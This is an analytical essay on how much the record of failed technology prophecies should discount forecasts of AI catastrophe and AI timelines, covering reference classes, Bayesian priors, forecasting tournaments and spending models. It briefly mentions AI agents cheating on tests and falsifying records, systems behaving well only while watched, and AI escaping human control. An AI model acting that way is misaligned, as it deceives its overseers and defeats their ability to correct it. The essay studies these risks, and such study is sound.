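How much a past failure tells us about AI depends partly on who gave the warning. Paul Ehrlich studied butterflies rather than crops, and Bertrand Russell had no special knowledge of how armies handle false alarms. Many of the people warning about AI helped to build it, and Mazur found that scientists' warnings were true more often than other people's, which counts in their favour. But scientists have also been wrong about the dangers of their own work. Physicists worried about igniting the atmosphere, and biologists paused their DNA experiments. Both alarms proved largely false, and the scientists' expertise helped mainly by letting them find this out.

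The sceptic can also question the builders' motives. A company that warns that its product might one day overpower humanity is also telling investors that the product will be immensely powerful. It may also hope for strict rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. A company risks little by talking about a future catastrophe, whereas admitting that a current product is hurting people invites lawsuits. So the fact that General Motors played down the danger of leaded petrol doesn't show that AI companies are warning against their own interests.

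Company warnings therefore deserve less weight than warnings from someone like Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks.

In many of the old cases, people could also check how the predicted harm would happen. Doctors had seen lead poison painters and potters for centuries, and programmers could set a computer's clock forward to 2000 and watch the software fail. With AI, researchers have watched agents cheat on tests and falsify records, but nobody has seen a system that could overpower humanity. This favours the sceptic, because an argument with many untested steps is more likely to be wrong somewhere. If a catastrophe requires five things to be true, and each is 80 percent likely given the ones before it, the chance of all five is about 33 percent. But experiments on AI have confirmed some of the behaviour people had warned about, whereas fears about recombinant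 DNA faded once scientists ran experiments.

Many AI timeline forecasts now give dates only a few years away. The main advantage of a near date is that we will soon know whether it was right. Past forecasts give little support for the idea that a short deadline makes a forecast more reliable, even though it leaves less time for an unforeseen invention or a change in politics to upset it. Ehrlich, Snow and Yardeni all predicted trouble within about a decade and were wrong, and forecasters who misjudge a technology's date usually set it too early.

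The record of past technologies is reassuring in large part because people corrected mistakes after they had caused harm. Governments phased out leaded petrol and CFCs after the damage had begun, and neither became a global catastrophe, partly because people had time to learn from the harm. People might not get a second chance to control an AI that had escaped. If so, cases where people recovered from their first mistake are weak evidence about what would happen with AI.

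Sceptics can reply that people have wrongly called dangers irreversible before, as Chargaff did with recombinant DNA. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting*, a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson said he expected concrete signs of trouble to appear before it was too late. The attack on Hugging Face looks like such a sign. It supports his prediction of warnings but weakens his conclusion that it was too early to put much effort into the problem.

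Programmers knew how to fix the Y2K bug before they started and lacked only time. Nobody has a reliable method for making a superhuman AI do what its makers intend, so the success of the Y2K repairs is a poor guide to AI risk. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noted, though, that companies already try to make their systems controllable because customers want products that follow instructions. That demand gives safety research steady funding, which Y2K repairs lacked until the deadline was close. But customers will pay for any system that seems to obey, including one that behaves well only while people are watching.

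### When to stop listing differences

People are good at explaining why their own case is special, and this often makes them wrong. Kahneman, in *Beware the 'inside view'*, describes a team he assembled in the 1970s to write a textbook on decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, he asked everyone how much longer it would take, and they guessed between one and a half and two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had done. Fox realised that about 40 percent had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. Fox also rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years later, but nobody ever used the book.

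Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argued that decision makers strongly tend to treat problems as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. Philip Tetlock found that good forecasters start with those statistics and then adjust for the details of the case. Caplan endorses this approach in Econlib's *Outside First* (2015) but argues that most people would do better with base rates alone. He scoffs at any forecast of a specific major disaster. Kahneman is more cautious, saying the outside view gives a rough idea of the answer "if the reference class is properly chosen".

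The textbook story is also about too much optimism. It gives us good reason to expect an AI company to take longer than planned to build human-level AI. But a plan to make that AI safe by a deadline resembles the textbook project at least as closely, so it will probably run late too. If the safety work falls further behind schedule than the AI does, taking the outside view raises the risk forecast.

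The best-known criticism of the method is Yudkowsky's *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. He accepts that it works for repeated tasks, where the new case closely resembles many earlier ones. In one study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, which is when they said they had finished similar work in the past. He argues that AI has no such set of similar cases, and that people choose whichever reference class supports what they already believe.

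People disagree about which past events to compare AI with, a dispute Yudkowsky calls "reference class tennis". One blogger compared the arrival of superhuman AI with religious beliefs in a coming new world, none of which had come true by the blogger's count. Hanson compared AI's arrival with the beginnings of farming and industry. Yudkowsky would choose the origin of life, and he points out that afterwards everyone will say AI belonged to whichever class gave the right answer. He mainly objects to people saying "outside view" to tell others to stop offering reasons.

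In *The Outside View's Domain*, Yudkowsky also objects to comparing things whose internal causes differ greatly. His example is Socrates' argument in Plato's *Phaedo* that the living must come from the dead because waking comes from sleep. The two pairs of opposites sound alike, but we can't learn what happens to the dead by studying sleep.

Hanson's own outside view implies a future very different from the present. By his figures, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the number of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years, and the number of farmers doubled every 860 years. The industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. Each kind of growth was roughly 60 to 270 times faster than the one before, so another jump of that size would make the economy double every three weeks to three months. In a 2023 post that *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, Hanson expects such a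 jump sometime in the next few centuries if past trends continue. Yudkowsky, quoted in *Model Combination and Adjustment*, thinks this is claiming to know too much. That seems right, since Hanson has only three earlier jumps to work from.

Hanson denies wanting to end the discussion, and says he has spent far more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments. In his view, everyone who thinks about AI has to simplify, and people should prefer simplifications that have worked before. Economists have long used "growth" successfully, whereas "self-improving intelligence" has hardly any record. Yudkowsky replies that once you remove the labels and list the plain facts about farming, they seem to have very little bearing on AI.

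*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* tests Hanson's approach by asking whether a single 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would kill everyone on Earth. People would answer by working out what the blast would do, not by consulting the history of economic growth. This shows that we need some understanding of causes to decide which trends are relevant. Hanson could accept that and still distrust long chains of reasoning about a machine that nobody has built.

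Hanson also groups AI fears with other fears about change. *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk* quotes him comparing them to fears about letting in too many immigrants or giving the young too much freedom to change traditions. The comparison is useful because the young do replace the old and change what they inherit, and most people accept this. But they accept it partly because the young are human and often their own children. The main disagreement is whether an AI's aims would be similarly acceptable.

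Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, thinks people should stop using the phrase "outside view". In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, he lists things he has heard people call by that name, including extending a trend, deferring to a survey, and feeling that an idea sounds too much like science fiction. He guesses that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class, so the research supporting Kahneman's method lends credibility to other habits that nobody has tested.

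Kokotajlo suggests calling a comparison an "analogy" when it rests on only a few cases or a loose similarity. Comparing AI with nuclear weapons or Y2K is an analogy in this sense. It can help identify what to look for, such as whether people could repair the damage, but it can't provide a reliable frequency.

Freitas-Groff finds the tennis objection "informative but not all that damning". Some reference classes are more plausible than others, and the exercise at least shows which comparison a person must accept to reach a high or low estimate. Freitas-Groff thinks the discussion should start with a reference class, and that other arguments can then change the estimate.

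### If AI belongs to no class

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction caused by AI has no usable reference class because it is "an event like no other". They add that the difficulty of finding a reference class is a matter of degree. Car insurers who use different sets of past data might get risk estimates that differ by 20 percent, which is good enough for insurance. A country leaving the euro is harder to classify, and an AI catastrophe is much harder still. They dismiss comparisons with extinct animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, because we can't learn from any of them whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

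A forecaster without a reference class might still have a reliable model. Scientists can estimate the risk from giant asteroids, for example, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand how size relates to frequency. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable model for AI, so they regard the published probabilities as guesses that governments shouldn't rely on.

If AI catastrophe resembles nothing in the past, then it doesn't resemble the famine Ehrlich predicted or the Y2K bug, and the failure of those predictions can't count against AI warnings. A sceptic who rejects the comparison with extinct animals because AI is unique therefore can't cite failed prophecies either. The sceptic also has no low base rate to fall back on when the arguments on both sides seem weak.

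Without a reference class, the forecasts lose support as well. Someone who gives a 10 percent chance of extinction can no longer point to what humans did to other species, and has to rely on causal arguments and experiments with existing AI. The lack of a reference class doesn't make the chance 50 percent either. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how readers would react if they announced an 80 percent chance that aliens would land within ten years. Readers would ask for evidence, and if there was none, they could reject the number without a history of failed alien predictions. For AI there is some evidence, since companies are openly trying to build superhuman systems and today's systems sometimes behave in ways their makers didn't intend, but it doesn't justify any particular number.

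Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless suspect that the published estimates are too high, because of who chooses to make them. That suspicion is about claims, so it doesn't need a class of similar events. But their own argument implies that nobody can measure the size of the bias. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a forecast below 1 percent. Telling them apart with a common scoring rule would take about 100 million forecasts if they answered different questions, and about 100,000 if they answered the same ones. Even 100,000 is too many to collect in practice. So a track record can't show whether a person who says 1 percent should have said one in a million.

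Narayanan and Kapoor also set aside reasons why the estimates might be too low, on the grounds that people who want to restrict AI have the burden of proof. That may be a good rule for limiting what governments do, but it doesn't make a catastrophe less likely. They then say that restrictions on AI development would probably increase the risk. One reader asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. The reader accepted their preference for policies that do good even if the danger is negligible, but wanted those policies to work if the danger is high, too.

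They acknowledge that their objection is much weaker for timeline forecasts. AI passes new milestones often enough for people to check who predicted them well. Past failures are also more relevant here. The errors of Simon, Good and Minsky are much stronger evidence about *AI 2027* than Ehrlich's are about Hinton. The comparison is still imperfect, because Simon was extrapolating from a handful of small programs, while forecasters today can check their predictions against new test results every few months.

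## How large a discount does the record support?

The size of the discount depends mainly on how confident the forecaster was. A run of ten failed warnings is a good reason to cut a 50 percent forecast of catastrophe by about four fifths, but a 5 percent forecast by only about a fifth. For timeline forecasts, the old errors and the recent ones call for opposite corrections. These calculations mix real figures with illustrative ones, and readers can replace the illustrative figures with their own.

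### Starting from a record with no extinctions

To estimate the risk of an event that has never happened, statisticians start with a prior over all the possible rates and update it on the cases. Dividing zero extinctions by the number of past inventions would give a risk of zero, but the absence of past extinctions doesn't rule out a future one, just as a new driver's first month without a crash doesn't show that she will never have one.

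Freitas-Groff used a standard prior called Beta(0.5, 0.5). In effect, it adds half an imaginary extinction and half an imaginary survival to the real record. After n threatening inventions and no extinctions, the chance that the next one kills everyone is 0.5/(n + 1). Freitas-Groff estimated the number of such inventions in more than one way. An estimate of about seven gives 0.5/8, or 6.3 percent, and a longer list of 81 gives 0.5/82, or 0.6 percent. (Grouping the inventions into about nine broad categories gives 5 percent.)

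The uniform prior, another common choice, treats every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. It adds one whole imaginary extinction and one whole survival, so the formula becomes 1/(n + 2) and the estimates nearly double.

| Prior | Before any cases | After 7 safe inventions | After 81 safe inventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 6.3% | 0.6% |
| Uniform | 50% | 11.1% | 1.2% |
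| Sceptic's prior (half an extinction in 500 imaginary cases) | 0.1% | 0.099% | 0.086% |

The first two priors are far too pessimistic. Beta(0.5, 0.5), for example, gives a 20 percent chance that more than nine in ten threatening inventions would wipe out humanity. The history of technology greatly lowers estimates that start from these priors, but it barely changes the estimate of the sceptic in the last row, who starts at one in a thousand and ends slightly lower. That sceptic may be right, but can't have got the starting figure from counting past inventions.

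Freitas-Groff thinks the 0.6 to 6.3 percent range should perhaps be treated as an upper bound, because it ignores other evidence, such as how long humans have survived. The same data also give a looser limit that doesn't need a prior. If more than about 5.5 percent of threatening inventions were fatal, humanity would have had less than a 1 percent chance of surviving 81 of them. With only seven inventions, the equivalent limit is about 48 percent, which rules out very little.

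Inventions are only one of the classes in Freitas-Groff's 2023 exercise. The figures below are for extinction within fifty years of superhuman AI.

| Reference class | Lowest to highest estimate | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more capable species | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Threatening inventions | 0.6 to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Serious defects in products such as cars and medicines | Almost 0 to 59% | 2.3% |
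| Today's AI systems killing everyone | 0 to 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Other alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% |

The range for species is wide because the estimate depends on which species count as newly intelligent. About half of all species of very large animals died out soon after humans reached them. If humans are the only relevant case, the estimate is 50 percent. If all eight living species of great ape count, it falls to 6.25 percent, because the other seven wiped out no other species. If all 450 or so primates count, it is 0.1 percent. The zeros and the estimates for today's AI deserve little weight, since Freitas-Groff had only a handful of fatal AI accidents to extrapolate from.

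The average over all the classes is between 0.03 and 4 percent, depending on the method of averaging. A sceptic and a worried reader could choose defensible figures from this table that differ by a factor of a hundred.

### Disasters that killed many people but not everyone

Smaller catastrophes do have a historical rate. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt combined lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and compared each death toll with the world population at the time. Since 1500, 11 events have killed at least 1 percent of humanity within a decade, so the chance of such an event has been about 2 percent a year. Events ten times as deadly were about ten times as rare, which puts the chance of one that kills a tenth of humanity at 0.2 percent a year, or about 5 percent over 25 years.

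All 11 of those events were wars, famines or epidemics. Steinhardt accepts that this should lower the prior for AI, because people have invented many technologies and none directly caused a catastrophe on that scale. But he also observes that the causes tended to be things that copy themselves and spread among victims with no defences, or groups of people working together to take land and power. AI systems can copy themselves and may learn to coordinate, which few earlier technologies could do. Steinhardt ends up adding 10 percentage points for AI to the 5 percent base rate.

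The 5 percent figure is far better supported than the 10 percent figure. But Steinhardt suspects that historians missed many early disasters, and the world has been unusually calm since about 1960, so the current rate could be higher or lower. The estimate also can't be extended to extinction. If the same pattern held for events that kill everyone, they would have a yearly chance of 0.02 percent, and our species would have had less than one chance in a trillion trillion of lasting 300,000 years.

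The base rate is a useful check on forecasts. At 0.2 percent a year, the chance of losing a tenth of humanity between 2022 and 2100 is about 14 percent. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave about 9 percent for such a disaster from any cause, including AI. The median superforecaster therefore already expected this century to be safer than the last five.

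### Ten failed warnings

Suppose ten people warn of ten different, independent disasters, and none of them happens. If each person correctly gave a 5 percent chance of disaster, the probability of that outcome was 60 percent (0.95^10). If each correctly gave a 50 percent chance, it was only 0.1 percent.

We can turn this into a discount for a reader who thinks these forecasters are equally likely to be right or to exaggerate tenfold. If they exaggerate tenfold, a stated 5 percent is really 0.5 percent. The last two columns show how much that reader should discount the next warning of the same kind.

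| Each forecaster said | Chance of ten failures if they are right | Chance if they exaggerate tenfold | Reader's estimate before | Reader's estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 95% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| 20% | 11% | 82% | 11% | 4.1% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 60% | 27.5% | 5.1% |

The ten failures cut the estimate by more than four fifths for the confident forecasters and by less than a fifth for the modest ones. The result for the modest forecasters doesn't depend much on the assumption of tenfold exaggeration. If the alternative is instead that there was never any danger, the failures still cut their estimate by only a quarter.

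Nearly all the famous failures belong in the bottom row or beneath it. Russell gave 75 percent and Yardeni 70 percent, while Snow and Ehrlich were certain. Yudkowsky's near-certainty that AI will kill everyone belongs with them, and a reader who knows nothing else about the arguments has good reason to lower it a lot. A researcher's forecast of 5 percent is a different kind of claim, and the old failures give little reason to lower it.

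The table probably overstates the discount, because it counts the warnings as independent. Ehrlich's many predictions of famine all depended on the same mistake about crops, so they should count as one or two failures. The discount also depends on the assumption that people who warned about famine and people who warn about AI exaggerate to a similar degree, which nobody has shown.

### Mixing a forecast with a prior

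Readers often face a single alarming forecast and a much lower prior of their own. Suppose the forecast is 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4, and the prior is 2 percent, or odds of 1 to 49. One way to combine them is to average their log-odds, the logarithms of the odds. With equal weights, this gives odds of 1 to 14, since 14 is the square root of 4 × 49, or a probability of 6.7 percent.

A reader who trusts the forecaster less can give the forecast a smaller weight, w:

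combined log-odds = w × (forecaster's log-odds) + (1 − w) × (prior log-odds)

| Weight on the 20% forecast | Averaging log-odds | Averaging the percentages |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 6.7% | 11% |
| One tenth | 2.6% | 3.8% |
| None | 2% | 2% |

Freitas-Groff used log-odds for one set of averages because ordinary averaging lets the largest number dominate. Averaging 20 percent with one in a million gives about 10 percent, and so does averaging it with one in a billion. Log-odds has the opposite weakness. A single answer of zero makes the whole average zero, so Freitas-Groff had to replace the zeros with the next lowest figure.

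The choice between the columns depends on what the reader doubts. Averaging log-odds is reasonable if the forecast and the prior are both rough measurements of the same thing. But people who cite failed prophecies usually question whether the forecaster knows anything at all. Suppose there is an even chance that the forecaster understands AI well and the risk is 20 percent, and that otherwise the risk is 2 percent. Weighting each risk by its probability gives 11 percent. With a one in ten chance that the forecaster is right, the same calculation gives 3.8 percent. In both cases, averaging the log-odds would discount the forecast too much.

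Readers can also easily apply the discount twice. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, lists the poor record of forecasts about advanced AI among the arguments that teams gave for low estimates of AI risk. Hadshar also reports that, on the timeline questions, one team noted about 75 years of optimistic predictions that had failed to allow for the difficulties. These forecasters had already lowered their estimates because of failed prophecies, so a reader who lowers them again for the same reason is counting the same evidence twice.

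### Moving the date later, then earlier

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked an expert panel when AI will outperform strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, assuming it happens before 2100. The median answer was 2050, 24 years after the survey. Simon and Newell's early chess forecast took four times as long to come true as they expected. Stretching the panel's wait by the same factor moves the date to 2122, which is past the 2100 limit the panel was asked to assume.

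The olympiad medal suggests a correction in the other direction. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the tournament's experts had given AI only an 8.6 percent chance of winning gold by 2025, the year it did. The panel's answers imply a 20 percent chance that AI reaches the milestone by 2039. If that chance builds up evenly from 2026, it reaches 8.6 percent around 2032, which is when AI would reach the milestone if the panel underestimates AI as much as the tournament's experts did.

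One correction gives 2122 and the other gives 2032. Applying both multiplies the five-and-a-half-year wait until 2032 by four, which gives 2048. That is almost the same as the panel's original 2050, but only by coincidence, so the match is no reason to trust that date.

A better approach is to match each correction to the kind of forecaster who erred. Simon and Newell were enthusiasts building the technology, so their delay applies best to today's enthusiasts. The AI Futures Project gives roughly even odds that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028, which was a little over a year away when the project published its forecast. Multiplying that wait by four, to match Simon and Newell's delay, gives 2031. The medal forecast came from a survey of experts, so its correction applies to the panel's forecast and gives 2032.

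The two groups now seem to agree, but correcting for other past errors gives different dates. Applying the theorem forecast's nearly sevenfold delay moves the enthusiasts' date to late 2034, and using the superforecasters' 2.3 percent for the medal moves the panel's date to late 2027.

The forecasts for the medal may also have been unusually far off. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecasts were close to the result on most benchmarks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier contest, run by Steinhardt from 2021 to 2023, in which both AI experts and superforecasters badly underestimated progress in mathematics. By the second year the machine learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters' estimates were still too low. A correction based on errors from 2022 is therefore probably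 too strong for experts today, and less so for superforecasters. The mixed record is a much better reason to widen the range of dates than to move its middle.

### What a later date does to the risk

Changing the date changes a risk forecast less than people tend to assume. The panel's answers imply a 40 percent chance that the milestone comes by 2050 and an 80 percent chance that it comes by 2100. If we assume, for illustration, that AI has a 5 percent chance of causing extinction soon after it arrives, the risk is 2 percent by 2050 and 4 percent by 2100.

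If every wait is twice as long as the panel predicts, the risk by 2050 falls to about 0.9 percent and the risk by 2100 to about 2.9 percent. The difference is risk that has moved to later years, so a delay makes people safer only if they use the extra time to make AI safer or if something stops it from being built.

The tournament's median forecasts of extinction from AI show the same effect. It defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

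| Extinction caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| By 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| By 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Hadshar reports a follow-up survey in which participants estimated the chance of human extinction if human-level AI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters said 1 percent by 2100 and 3 percent by 2200, while the experts said 6 and 7 percent. The superforecasters therefore placed most of the danger from such an AI between 2100 and 2200, which a forecast ending in 2100 leaves out.

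The superforecasters' risk estimate was low partly because they expected human-level AI to come late. They gave it only a 13 percent chance of arriving by 2070 and put the risk at 1 percent if it did, which multiplies to 0.13 percent. The 2026 panel's answers imply about a 60 percent chance of arrival by 2065. Someone who trusts the superforecasters about the danger and the panel about the date should put the risk by 2100 at 0.6 percent or more. Using the panel's date also raises the experts' figure from 1.2 percent (20 percent of 6 percent) to 3.6 percent. These products are rough, because multiplying medians gives only an approximation and the panel's definition covered only non-physical work, which is easier to achieve. But they show that a sceptic about AI's dangers who underestimated its speed should raise the risk forecast, even if they think AI is no more dangerous than before.

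### Why scores can't settle tiny risks

It would help to know whether the people who say 3 percent or the people who say 0.38 percent are better at judging small risks. No realistic track record could show this, for the reason Narayanan and Kapoor give in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Their proof takes two otherwise perfect forecasters, one of whom never goes below 1 percent, and compares the cost of that habit with the effect of luck on their scores:

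1. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, the forecasters differ on only one question in a hundred.
2. On those questions, the exaggeration costs about 0.0025 points on average under the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Over all the questions, the cost is 0.000025 points each.
3. Luck moves the score on a single question by about 0.3 points. Over N questions, its effect on the average shrinks to 0.3 divided by the square root of N.
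4. For luck to shrink below 0.000025 points, N has to be more than 100 million.

Under the Brier score, another common method, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome, the number is about a trillion.

A forecast that is too low is much easier to detect than one that is too high. Suppose a forecaster says one in a million when the true probability is 1 percent. After 100 such questions, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of the events has happened, and each one brings a penalty of about 14 points. If the forecast were zero, the penalty would be infinite. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a forecaster who isn't sure has a reason to report the higher end of the range.

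That isn't necessarily a bias. Someone who is 90 percent sure that a risk is one in a million, and otherwise thinks it is 1 percent, should report the weighted average, about 0.1 percent. This is a thousand times higher than the figure they think most likely. The argument is a good reason not to treat a forecaster's record in politics or economics as proof of skill at estimating tiny risks, but it doesn't show that the published estimates are too high.

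The tournament tried to get around the problem by rewarding people for predicting one another's forecasts. The most successful fifth of the superforecasters gave extinction from AI by 2100 a 0.088 percent chance, and the most successful fifth of the experts gave it 0.24 percent. The superforecasters came out ahead because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and Hadshar points out that they are a fairly small social group who have often discussed forecasts together. Their success therefore lends little support to the lower numbers, since they could have predicted their colleagues' forecasts well without knowing whether AI is dangerous.

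### What 1 percent or 0.1 percent would justify

A reader who applies every reasonable discount might still end up with an AI risk of 1 percent or 0.1 percent. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates how much spending each figure would justify. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country produces per person in a year.

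That doesn't justify spending so much, because the money might not reduce the risk. In Jones's main case, the risk is 1 percent over the next decade. Spending a whole year's national income would remove a quarter of it, and no amount could remove more than half. On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of national income every year for the decade, nearly as much as Americans spend on health care. That share falls to 8.3 percent if the risk is 0.5 percent, and to zero if the risk is 0.1 percent. By Jones's formula, spending stops being worthwhile when the risk falls to somewhere between a quarter and a third of 1 percent.

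The difference between a 1 percent risk and a 0.1 percent risk matters a great deal in Jones's model, and the record of failed prophecies can't show which is right. Jones also ran 10 million simulations that varied the risk from 0 to 2 percent, along with the other assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of national income, but it was zero in a third of the simulations. These results place no value on future generations. Counting one future generation the same size as the present population raises the main estimate to 29.5 percent.

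Jones gets zero for a 0.1 percent risk because the model assumes that safety spending is fairly ineffective. Removing that risk completely would still be worth $10,000 per person, so a cheap measure that worked well could be worth taking. The 15.8 percent also depends on a guess about what safety research can achieve, which nobody has measured.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to this way of setting policy. They point out that even a 1 percent risk to billions of lives could seem to justify draconian measures, such as stopping AI development, and they think it would be very unwise to do that based on numbers with no sound method behind them. In their view, a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people can't simply reject. They also doubt that officials understand such numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her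 own 15 percent estimate of doom as optimistic.

This is a stronger objection to bans than to research, because paying for safety tests restricts nobody's freedom except through taxes. Opponents of a ban also have some support from Jones, who found in earlier work that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI would greatly reduce deaths from disease. But a government that refuses to use any number still has to decide how much to spend, and if it spends nothing, it is acting as though the risk were very small or impossible to reduce.

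The superforecasters' choices suggest that a low estimate needn't lead to inaction. When asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the major threats to humanity, they gave AI the largest share, as the experts did. They put nuclear war ahead of AI only in the survey after the tournament, when they were asked to divide $50 billion as if nobody were yet spending anything on these threats.
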